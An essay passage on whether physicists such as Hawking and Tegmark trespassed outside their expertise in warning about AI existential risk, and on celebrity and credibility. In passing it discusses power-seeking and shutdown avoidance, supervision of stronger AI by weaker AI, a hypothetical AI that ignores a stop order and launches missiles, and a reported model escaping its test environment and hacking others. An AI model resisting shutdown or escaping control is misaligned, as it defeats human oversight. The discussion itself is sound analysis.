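Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran trials and found that they did neither. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as the standard case of an expert who passes judgement in another field without the competence to do so. For Ballantyne, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill, or both.

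Pauling strayed into a question that plainly belonged to medicine, but some questions span several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and any specialist who answers one confidently is likely to be trespassing on another field. He thinks this happens all the time and that most trespassers don't notice. In his view, unless they have a good defence, they should either acquire the missing expertise or hold their opinions less firmly.

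He considers three defences of trespassing and finds that each rarely works. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. An astronomer can fairly say this of astrology, but people are too quick to say it about fields they don't know. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, but if it did, the argument would probably be over. The third is that the trespasser's skills transfer to the other field.

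Skills do sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot an air gun at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others when the experimenters changed the depth. But both tasks involved shooting the same gun at a target under water. When other researchers asked children for the age of a ship's captain who had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, about three quarters gave a number. They had applied a habit from arithmetic lessons to a question that arithmetic could not answer.

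Physicists who hear Good's argument about self-improving machines may recognise a chain reaction. A chain reaction in uranium grows if each neutron releases more than one further neutron on average, and dies out if it releases fewer. Similarly, a self-improving AI would take off if each gain in ability led to a larger one, and would level off if the gains shrank. The analogy states the question well, but physicists measured the number for uranium in 1939, and nobody knows the equivalent number for AI. It depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much computing power it takes to test them, and physicists don't learn either of these from training in nuclear physics.

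Ballantyne objects to confident answers, not to curiosity, so the physicists' wording helps them. Hawking said that full AI *could* end the human race, which is a much weaker claim than that it probably will. Ballantyne also suggests that people who have to trespass on another field should work with a colleague from that field who can test their answers. The three physicists of 2014 wrote with Russell, who was about as well qualified for that role as anyone they could have found. The weakness, which Ballantyne recognises, is that an outsider can't easily tell whether the colleague's opinions are typical. Russell's were not, since most others in his field had said nothing on the subject or thought it premature.

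Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than philosophers have thought, but that they must also know whom to defer to and take the existing debate very seriously. The 2014 article falls short of this standard. It told readers that little serious research addressed the problem, and did not explain why most AI researchers were unworried. It could have described their reasons in a paragraph and answered them.

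### The parts of the claim

The question of whether AI poses an existential risk combines at least five others: whether anyone can build superintelligence, when, what goals it would have, whether people could control it, and how societies would respond.

Physics has most to offer on whether AI could surpass human intelligence at all. Brains are physical objects, and physicists can estimate roughly how far they are from the physical limits on computation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for some 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that limit. Its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, pass perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Even if each signal is equivalent to erasing a thousand bits, the brain is far from the limit. This doesn't show that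 more computation would bring much more intelligence. Computer scientists know of problems that no machine could solve in practice, however fast, and neuroscientists may yet find that brains do something more sophisticated than the number of signals suggests.

People who work in machine learning know most about when advanced AI might arrive, because they see what present methods can and can't do. Economists who study how long investors will keep paying for larger systems also have relevant expertise, as do engineers who design chips and power stations. Physicists can set an upper limit on hardware performance, but it is so high that it is almost no help in predicting the date.

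Machine learning expertise helps in predicting what a superintelligent machine would aim at, because its aims would depend partly on its training. The question also involves what any capable agent would do. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that machines with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help them achieve it. Omohundro has a doctorate in physics, but his argument draws on the economic theory of rational choice, not on physics. Researchers can now test parts of the argument on working AI systems, which nobody could do in 2014.

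Whether people could control an advanced AI system is a question for computer security and safety engineering as well as ML, and physics has little to add to it. Security and safety engineers are used to asking how a system could fail when an intelligent adversary is trying to make it fail, which most ML research doesn't require.

The social question calls for historians, economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations. A few physicists have relevant experience. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and later helped to run the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. But he learned about treaties through decades of meetings, so other physicists can't be assumed to know as much about them.

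The parts that ML insiders know best need not be the ones that matter most to the answer. In a report of 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk, by 2070, of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power. He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65 per cent.
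2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40 per cent.
4. Some of them seek power in harmful ways: 65 per cent.
5. This leads to humanity permanently losing power: 40 per cent.
6. That is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His original estimate was about 5 per cent, and he later raised it to more than 10. If a machine learning expert had proved to him that the first step, building the relevant AI systems, was certain to be feasible, the original estimate would have risen to 8 per cent. If a historian had persuaded him that societies nearly always recover from comparable disasters, and he had cut the fifth probability from 40 to 5 per cent, it would have fallen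 to 0.6 per cent. All six probabilities are his own judgement, and a different breakdown would give a different total. But people who know a great deal about the first step and little about the fifth shouldn't be very sure of the overall estimate.

### How far ML insiders trespass

Bengio was speaking within his field in 2016 when he said that machine-learning systems improved slowly and only in specialised ways. So was Ng when he described the state of machine translation. They went beyond their expertise if they then gave a confident answer about humanity's future. LeCun did so when he said that people would have to be very stupid to let an existential threat develop, and so does any machine-learning expert who is confident of catastrophe.

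LeCun and Brooks might reply that the field of AI safety has nothing to teach them. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2015, when the field had few results and no experiments. But they needed to examine the field before saying so, and there is some evidence that many AI researchers haven't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many were unfamiliar with the concepts that safety researchers use. The survey is too small to represent the whole profession, and experts' unfamiliarity with these concepts doesn't show that the field is sound. But it does suggest that someone can have a degree in ML without having considered the arguments about risk.

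People who work in machine learning still stray less far outside their expertise than Hawking did. They have direct evidence, which Hawking lacked, about when advanced AI might arrive and how training shapes a system's behaviour. A listener who could consult only one profession should choose theirs. The credential objection would have them dismiss a warning on the strength of their profession alone, but they don't know enough about the other subjects AI risk involves to do that.

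### Physicists who moved into machine learning

Tegmark is hard to classify by profession. He began publishing on machine learning in the mid-2010s. In a 2017 paper, he, Henry Lin and David Rolnick used ideas from physics to explain why neural networks of modest size work so well. They argued that such networks would fail at most mathematically possible tasks, but that the tasks people care about are unusually easy because the laws of nature are simple and complex things are built from simpler ones.

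In 2020 the physicist Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu published AI Feynman, a program that looks for the formula behind a table of numbers. It uses features that physicists expect formulas to have, such as symmetry and consistent units. In a test on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, it recovered all of them, while the best earlier software had recovered 71. A physicist's skill clearly transferred here, though it helped that the task was to rediscover physics.

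Tegmark's later work has drawn more attention and more criticism. In 2023 he and Wes Gurnee reported that they could read the latitude and longitude of cities, and the dates of historical events, from the internal activity of a language model. Tegmark said on social media that the model contained a literal model of the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that finding correlations with a map is not the same as finding an understanding of geography. In 2024 Ziming Liu, Tegmark and others proposed a new kind of neural network, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network. It learns the shape of a function on each connection, while ordinary networks learn only the connection's strength. A leading ML conference chose the paper for an oral presentation. Within months, a group at the National University of Singapore compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters or equal computation,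 and found that ordinary networks did better on every task they tried except representing formulas.

Other researchers use Tegmark's results and argue with them, as they do with any active colleague's, so he has contributory expertise in ML. Some of it now bears directly on AI risk. In 2025 he and three co-authors studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one by having models compete in four games and rating their skill on a chess-style scale. They estimated that when the stronger AI was rated 400 points higher, supervision would succeed about half the time in a debate and less than 14 per cent of the time in the other three games. An outsider could not have produced this evidence about control, although the games are very different from a real company or army. Tegmark is still as much an amateur about how governments will behave as he was in 2014.

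The Nobel committee made the classification harder still in 2024, when it gave the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hopfield is a physicist. In 1982 he described a network whose units are each either on or off, like atoms in a magnet that point up or down. He gave every state of the network an energy,

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

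where sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The network changes one unit at a time in whatever way lowers the energy. If an engineer sets the connections so that the stored memories lie at low points, a network that starts from a damaged memory will roll down to the complete one. Hinton and his colleagues then used the statistical physics of Ludwig Boltzmann to build a network that could learn such patterns for itself.

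Hinton is not a physicist, and said so when he won the prize. He had dropped physics after his first year at university because he found the mathematics too hard, and his doctorate is in AI. The prize is therefore no new evidence of his authority on AI, which was already as great as anyone's. Hopfield helped to found the field, and after the award he said he found it unnerving that nobody properly understands how modern systems work. But a person's expertise can become dated, and he was 91 and had not built the systems he was talking about. His expertise on those systems was closer to Collins's than to Hinton's.

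Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei both moved from physics to AI. Amodei earned a doctorate in physics at Princeton, studying networks of living nerve cells. He was working in Andrew Ng's laboratory at Baidu in February 2015, when Ng compared fear of evil AI with fear of overpopulation on Mars. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University who had worked on particles and gravity. In 2021 they and others founded the AI company Anthropic, where Amodei is now chief executive and Kaplan is chief science officer.

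In 2020 they and several colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with Kaplan as first author. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. When data and computing power were not in short supply, the loss followed a simple rule:

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many values cut the loss by about 16 per cent, and the rule held over several orders of magnitude. Physicists are used to looking for such power laws, and this one gave companies a reason to expect that larger models would be better. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the advice that came with it was wrong in one important respect: companies should have spent more of their computing power on additional data and less on larger models. Even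 so, the paper shaped the industry's plans, and it is hard to think of a better track record for former outsiders.

The credential objection can't be used against these two, because they build AI, and Amodei has often warned that it could be catastrophic. But the scaling law predicts a model's loss, not what goals a model with that loss would have or whether people could control it. Their company also sells AI, so Goldman's question about interests applies to them as it did to Ng and LeCun. A seller's warning may advertise the product's power or support regulations that smaller rivals can't afford, even if it seems to go against the seller's interest.

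### Tobacco and climate

Frederick Seitz is a better example than Hawking for people who distrust physicists outside physics. Seitz was a distinguished solid-state physicist and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1979 he became a consultant to the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and helped it choose medical research to fund, in a programme worth $45 million. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* how the industry used such research to draw attention to causes of disease other than smoking. In 1998 Seitz wrote a letter to American scientists supporting a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty. An accompanying article looked as if it came from the Academy's own journal, and the Academy announced that it had nothing to do with the petition.

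Seitz's case is easy to judge by Goldman's tests. A company with a great deal to lose was paying him, and specialists in lung disease had measured the harm he was helping to cast doubt on. Collins and colleagues point out that when a journalist discovers that tobacco or oil companies are paying a scientist, the public can see a reason to discount what he says without understanding the science. Nobody with a similar stake was paying the physicists who warned about AI, and in 2014 they were not contradicting a body of measurements. Most AI researchers had not studied the danger.

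The cases are still alike in that Seitz's rank in one science lent weight to his opinions in others. The trouble was that he had not spent his career studying the climate, not that he was a physicist. Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for modelling the climate, had spent their careers on it. Someone who knew only that all three had won high honours in physics could not have told which of them to believe.

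### If the best researchers disagree

Since 2023, winners of AI's highest prize have disagreed publicly about the danger AI poses. Some people conclude that the field of AI risk is too immature to have experts. They argue that an expert is someone who knows the answers, and that nobody can claim to know an answer that equally able colleagues reject.

This argument would count against every scientific field, since capable scientists disagree at the edge of all of them. The physicists Collins studied argued for years over whether one of them, Joseph Weber, had detected gravitational waves. They were experts throughout the dispute, because they knew which instruments to trust and what would count as a detection, and they eventually concluded that Weber was mistaken. Disagreement about a hybrid question also may not reflect the maturity of any of the fields involved. For example, two chemists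 can disagree about whether a chemical weapons treaty will work without casting doubt on chemistry.

AI researchers also disagree about matters inside their field, such as whether present methods can lead to human-level AI. They can't settle the final question by experiment, as physicists might with a better detector. Experiments can show whether existing systems deceive their users or resist correction, but the results may not hold for far more capable ones. So the argument is partly right. An expert in Goldman's strong sense has to have a substantial body of true beliefs about the main question, and perhaps nobody does on AI risk. In his weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence, the arguments and what leading researchers make of them. Many people qualify in that sense, though Hawking in 2014 probably did not.

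If no one is an authority on AI risk, the objection that physicists lack the right credentials loses most of its force, because their critics' dismissals have no authority either. This doesn't make the physicists more credible, since their fame was never evidence about AI. Ignorance about the risk is a reason to distrust very high and very low estimates of it, whoever gives them, but it doesn't make every opinion equally good.

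Philosophers disagree about what the public should do in such a case. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik argue that a person has expert authority only if the public regards them as an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. He is surely right that the public's belief can't make anyone knowledgeable, since its belief in Pauling didn't make him an authority on vitamins.

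The public has the right to decide how much risk it will accept. Collins and colleagues imagine that the strong gravitational waves Weber claimed to have found, which physicists had long since rejected, might cause cancer in people who live near power lines. Physicists would have no reason to change their estimate that such waves almost certainly don't exist, but politicians might still have to take the possibility seriously because much more would depend on it. Similarly, a government could accept everything Ng said in 2015 about the state of machine learning and still decide to fund research on how to control it.

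## The charge of borrowing scientific fame

*Borrowed celebrity* is the use of fame earned in one field to win belief or attention for a claim in another. Suppose a town invites a famous footballer to open a public meeting on flood defences. His fame may draw people who then stay to hear an engineer explain why the dykes are weak. But if they believe the dykes are weak because the footballer said so, they have treated his fame as evidence, even though he knows no more about dykes than they do. Hawking knew more about computers than a footballer knows about dykes, but his critics suspected that the public believed him largely because he was famous.

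### The critics' complaint

Mike McRae, an Australian science writer, made the charge two days after Hawking's BBC interview, in Skeptic's *Beware the Dystopian Visions of Celebrity Scientists* (2014). He reminded readers that Hawking had already speculated about hostile aliens, whose arrival might go as badly for humans as Columbus's did for Native Americans. McRae used the term "expert-creep" for this habit of scientists celebrated in one discipline making public statements on matters outside their experience. He thought the media's love of sound bites and figureheads encouraged it, and admitted it was unfair to single out Hawking. He was bothered by the effect on AI researchers, who already had to justify their work to the public and field questions about *The Terminator*, and few of whom had anything like Hawking's audience.

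A reader replied in the comments that anyone may voice a worry, and that the AI experts should refute it. McRae answered that he did not want to censor anybody, but that Hawking's fame did not put him on equal ground with the average AI expert. He added that experts struggle to find time to explain to lay people why a wrong idea is wrong. This is his best argument, because it applies even when a celebrity only wants to be heard. A single sentence from Hawking could reach millions of people, while an AI researcher might need an hour to answer it properly and would reach a few hundred.

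But the argument assumes that Hawking's idea is wrong. McRae compared him to doctors who oppose vaccination and to James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who McRae said had voiced well-refuted opinions outside his field. Specialists had tested and rejected those claims, but nobody had refuted Hawking's. McRae also wrote that people earn the right to an opinion through years of experience. That standard would rule out his own opinion, since he had learned about the subject from what he called a crash course, for a radio documentary in 2009.

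Six weeks later, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticised journalists. The Future of Life Institute had just published its open letter on research priorities, and CNET and BBC News had reported it under alarming headlines. The article pointed out that neither story quoted anyone who had helped write the letter. For context, the reporters had used Hawking and Musk, neither of whom specialised in AI. The writer thought their "endlessly recycled quotes" were valuable to reporters in a hurry, who could cite the fears of two geniuses without interviewing anyone. The article conceded that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, but called them a very small minority.

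Another critic questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. Hawking spoke at the opening of a Cambridge centre for AI research in October 2016, and the critic responded in The Conversation that talk of an existential threat attracts "generous funding and an opportunity to rub shoulders with the tech elite". Hawking was famous enough to meet rich people without such talk, so the suspicion fits the institutes better than it fits him.

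The same critic also argued that AI was more likely to go wrong through incompetence than through malice, and imagined an AI in charge of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack, takes the president's shaky voice as a sign that someone is coercing him, and launches the missiles, ending humanity. The critic blamed human incompetence for this and saw the real dangers of AI as economic and social. Even so, the example is an existential catastrophe caused by a machine that pursued its objective and ignored an order to stop, which is close to what Hawking feared.

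### Advocates, newsrooms and Hawking himself

Journalists did much of the borrowing. *The Independent* put only Hawking's name above an article by four people, and reporters covering the 2015 letter linked him to a document that was mostly about other things. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that the popular press went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over, which did not greatly worry him and his colleagues. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence.

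Krakovna had a reason to play down superintelligence, since the institute wanted the support of AI researchers who disliked the subject. Musk soon announced that he was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute would hand out as grants, and he warned of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine then had to add a correction, in which the writer admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The institute had complained about coverage that relied on Musk, a famous non-specialist, but it now had his funding and a warning from him that the press could quote.

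The institute also made use of Hawking. In October 2015 he answered readers' questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) republished the answers on the institute's website in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Tegmark introduced Hawking as "our Scientific Advisory Board member", which was fair enough, since it disclosed a connection that the 2014 article had left out. He also listed four news outlets that had covered the session. The post shows that the advocates valued Hawking's publicity and helped to spread it.

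The first question came from someone who taught AI and kept having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher thought that the media exaggerated the danger and that the real problem was software that ruthlessly optimises whatever function people have written for it, and asked whether Hawking's view could be reconciled with that. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people said. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill anyway.

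A recent graduate in AI asked Hawking whether he was warning about current systems or about the distant future. Hawking meant the future, but he said that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and he told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would come in their lifetime. A biologist objected that evolution had given animals their urge to compete and that an AI would have no such history. Hawking accepted that a designed AI could have any goals, but he cited Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to survive and acquire resources.

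These answers address one of McRae's complaints, that Hawking seemed to expect an AI to get its drives from some nearly mystical realm instead of from its code. Hawking's account has nothing mystical in it. The answers are also more careful than his line to the BBC about the end of the human race. Hawking was less careful about the outcome, which he thought was likely to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He gave no reason why it should not fall somewhere in between, as it has with most technologies. He was also partly to blame for the headlines, since he had supplied the sentence that the headline writers used.

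### How Hawking became a celebrity

In January 2012, before the dispute about AI began, Declan Fahy, who studies science journalism, argued in the Columbia Journalism Review that the media had made Hawking the world's most famous living scientist, and that Hawking had helped them. For his seventieth birthday, Hawking gave an interview about the expansion of the universe and his greatest scientific mistake. When the interviewer asked what he thought about most during the day, he answered, "Women. They are a complete mystery." CBS, *The Guardian* and others led with that answer. His bestseller *A Brief History of Time* ends by saying that a complete theory of physics would let us "know the mind of God", and he later wrote that cutting the line might have halved the sales.

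Hawking's fame was also a poor guide to his rank among physicists. Fahy cites a 1999 poll in which the magazine *Physics World* asked about 130 physicists to name the five people who had contributed most to their subject. Einstein got 119 votes, Richard Feynman 23, Paul Dirac 22 and Hawking one. Even an excellent physicist could do badly in this poll, because the competition included every physicist in history. In *Underselling Hawking*, published in Inference, one of his first doctoral students defends him against a biography by Charles Seife that attributes his standing largely to self-promotion, but grants that the media sometimes exaggerated his status as a physicist. Newspaper readers had weak grounds for inferring Hawking's scientific rank from his fame, and weak grounds for inferring good judgement about AI from that rank.

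Specialists can make the same mistake. Fahy reports that Jeremy Dunning-Davies, a physicist at the University of Hull, wrote in 1993 that journals had rejected colleagues' papers simply because their results disagreed with Hawking's. This is one physicist's account of his colleagues' complaints, and authors seldom think a rejection was fair. But if it is true, referees who could have checked the mathematics deferred to Hawking's reputation instead.

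In *Hawking Incorporated*, the anthropologist of science Hélène Mialet argues that the Hawking whom the public knew depended on a large network of assistants, students, nurses, institutions and journalists. In a talk that EPIC published, she describes a paradox that also applies to presidents and managers: the more powerful a person becomes, the more infrastructure he needs, and the more infrastructure he gets, the more he seems to stand alone.

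Something similar happened with the 2014 article, which owed much to Russell's London talk. Hawking's fame got the article read, but it also drew attention away from Russell's signature, which should have counted most with readers who wanted an expert's opinion.

### What a famous outsider's warning is worth

Take the earlier listener again, who starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. All the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a famous scientist outside AI has a 6 per cent chance of publicly warning about it if the risk is high, and a 5 per cent chance if the risk is low. The listener multiplies the odds by 6/5:

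(1/9) × (0.06/0.05) = 1.2/9

That is a little under 12 per cent. Now suppose an AI researcher, who could lose funding and colleagues' goodwill by speaking up, has a 6 per cent chance of warning if the risk is high but only a 1 per cent chance if it is low. The researcher's warning raises the listener's estimate that the risk is high to 40 per cent, or odds of 6 to 9.

| Who gives the warning (invented figures) | Chance if the risk is high | Chance if the risk is low | Listener moves from 10% to |
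|---|---|---|---|
| One famous outsider, chosen in advance | 6% | 5% | 11.8% |
| One AI researcher, chosen in advance | 6% | 1% | 40% |
| At least one of 100 famous outsiders | 99.8% | 99.4% | 10.03% |

The last row accounts for how editors choose whom to quote. An editor who wants a famous scientist to warn about AI can search among all of them. If there are a hundred, each like the outsider in the first row and each deciding independently, the chance that at least one gives a warning is 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰ if the risk is high and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ if it is low. Both are above 99%, so a reader who learns only that some famous scientist is worried has learned almost nothing about the risk. The same is true of a reassuring expert whom an editor picked for balance. Fifty newspapers printing the same quotation from Hawking also count as only one warning.

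People can reasonably disagree about how likely Hawking was to warn about AI if the danger was real, and how likely if it was not. His remarks about aliens, which McRae mentioned mainly to tease him, bring the two chances closer together, because someone who raises the alarm about several remote dangers is more likely to raise it about AI whatever the facts are. But Hawking wrote his first warning with Russell. A critic who thinks Hawking's warning was no evidence at all has to believe that he would have been just as likely to give it if Russell had told him the danger was trivial. That seems unlikely, so the warning was probably some evidence. Most of its weight came from Russell, though, and a listener who had already taken Russell's opinion into account should have changed their view very little more because of Hawking's.

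None of this arithmetic applies to a reader who judges the argument about goals and the anthill on its merits. The reader may have come across it because of Hawking's fame, but can assess it without trusting him.

### Experiments on who gives the message

The charge also includes a factual claim, that people believe a famous scientist more readily than someone else who says the same thing. In the classic test of this, reported in 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on four topics, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four topics, about three times as many students shifted toward the article's position when they thought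 the source was trustworthy. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because the students remembered the claims but no longer connected them with the sources.

Credentials can matter, at least for a while. But few sources differ as much in credibility as Oppenheimer and *Pravda* did to American students during the Cold War. Atomic power was also close to Oppenheimer's own field, so his authority on it was not borrowed.

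A recent experiment on AI found that the content of a text affected readers' opinions a great deal, but its source made almost no difference. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI's effect on the environment, which was either favourable or unfavourable and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth read nothing. The participants then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively.

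The messenger had a detectable effect on only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With that many comparisons, chance would produce about one such result. The experiment still doesn't rule out that the public defers to Hawking, because the scientist in it was not a celebrity. The journalist was also reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority behind them. And the topic was electricity use, on which people may feel less need for guidance than on human extinction.

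Other studies cover topics closer to extinction but don't isolate the effect of who is speaking. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about statements on AI by well-known people. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. But the pollsters removed the names to avoid biasing the answers. If they had shown the names to a random half of the sample, they would have measured how much the pope's name adds to agreement.

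Field tested how different arguments about AI safety changed the views of 111 AI experts. Each argument came with its own author, so a change in views could be due to the argument or to its author. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) varied the source and the content separately in a survey of Americans, but its messages were about racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models.

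In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on focus groups of American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of it, and they ran the companies building the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the three names with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect.

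These were small group discussions with different people in each round, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is some evidence against the view that warnings fail for lack of credentials, since Altman and Amodei run two of the leading AI companies and their word did not persuade the conservatives. Listeners also consider whether a speaker is honest and has their interests at heart. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that Americans are not polarised about AI itself, but that supporters of the two parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A famous physicist's name would probably help with some audiences more than others.

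When asked whom they trust on AI safety, people tend to name specialists. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), American adults named AI researchers at universities and non-profit organisations among the sources they trusted for guidance, and one adult in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns on the subject, and what people say about trust may not match what changes their minds.

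None of these studies gave people the same extinction warning from a physicist and from an AI researcher. A good test would also need a third group that read the warning without a name, to show whether the physicist's name added anything. Until someone runs that test, the claim that Hawking's fame made people believe in the danger is plausible but unproven, and the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues gives it little support.

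### Whether the subject needed someone famous

Defenders of the physicists can reply that somebody famous had to raise the subject because the specialists were avoiding it. Fahy told The Irish Times, in *Adding celebrity to the equation*, that in general celebrity scientists can help to popularise ideas that might otherwise languish in academia. An essay in Scientific American adds that good scientists are easy to ignore because they are tentative, whereas Hawking "would never be ignored". These are reasons to use fame to draw attention to a claim, but not to believe the claim because Hawking made it.

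Russell's account of his colleagues' silence supports the first half of the reply, but it is harder to show that fame ended the silence. The most important early step was the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where about 70 researchers met to discuss AI safety. According to Popular Science, the organisers planned it at least six months ahead and told no reporters about it. They had therefore started by July 2014, five months before Hawking gave his best-known warning to the BBC, so that warning can't have prompted the meeting. The article of that spring might have helped, and so might *Superintelligence*, a long book published that summer by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher then little known outside his field.

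Fame was still useful. Musk recommended Bostrom's book to his followers in August 2014, which brought it many readers, and his $10 million donation paid for research that few other donors would have supported. The subject would probably have reached AI researchers without celebrities, but more slowly and with less money.

The publicity also caused problems. Selman and his colleagues had hoped their letter would calm the public, but they ended up explaining that they had not called for protection from killer machines. There is less support for critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Fabrizio Gilardi, Emma Hoes and colleagues at the University of Zurich tested this claim on more than 10,000 people, and Huber reports that those who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to AI's present dangers.

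Getting a hearing also doesn't guarantee that the audience will act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children did best. Neither that result nor the dial tests show how people would have reacted in 2014. But the August 2026 groups had a real incident to consider, and it could alarm them whether or not they trusted a famous person. Hawking had no such incident to point to, and a newspaper that wanted to put the danger on its front page had little to use except an argument and his reputation.

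## Recruiting AI researchers as signatories

Critics complained that Hawking and Tegmark did not work in AI, so the obvious reply was to collect signatures from people who did. Tegmark's institute was doing this within a year of its launch. By 2026, other groups, including AI company employees and a professional body that wanted to calm the public, had also collected signatures. The signatures show that some of the people who build AI worry about it. Whether they show more depends on what each signatory agreed to, and the texts differ greatly.

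### Puerto Rico and the first open letter

The Future of Life Institute built its January 2015 conference around AI researchers. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee. Nine were AI researchers or founders of DeepMind, including Russell, Norvig and Hassabis. The other two were an economist and Tegmark, the only physicist. The programme lists no working physicist as a speaker or panellist, whereas the physicist Wilczek had spoken on AI at the institute's launch.

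The session closest to Hawking's warning, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was an exception. Only one of its four speakers, Bart Selman, was an AI researcher. The others were Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk. Two more AI researchers, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, sat on the panel, but a critic could still have objected that people outside the field gave most of the talks on superintelligence.

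The organisers kept reporters out, and nobody could share what a participant had said without that person's permission. These rules made sense because AI researchers had avoided the subject partly for fear of looking like cranks. But the public could not find out how many of them the discussion had persuaded, and had to judge mainly by the open letter that came out about a week later.

The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should try to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. They came closest to a warning when they mentioned "potential pitfalls" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter, though a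 separate document on research topics has a section on superintelligence.

Russell's name comes first on the letter, followed by that of Tom Dietterich, then president of the field's main professional association. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and the three founders of DeepMind are all among the first thirteen. Hawking comes after more than forty others, and Wilczek and Tegmark are further down. Hawking had been more prominent in 2014, when *The Independent* named only him. By the time the association's magazine printed the letter in late 2015, nearly 7,000 people had signed it, including many senior AI researchers as well as artists, filmmakers and health workers.

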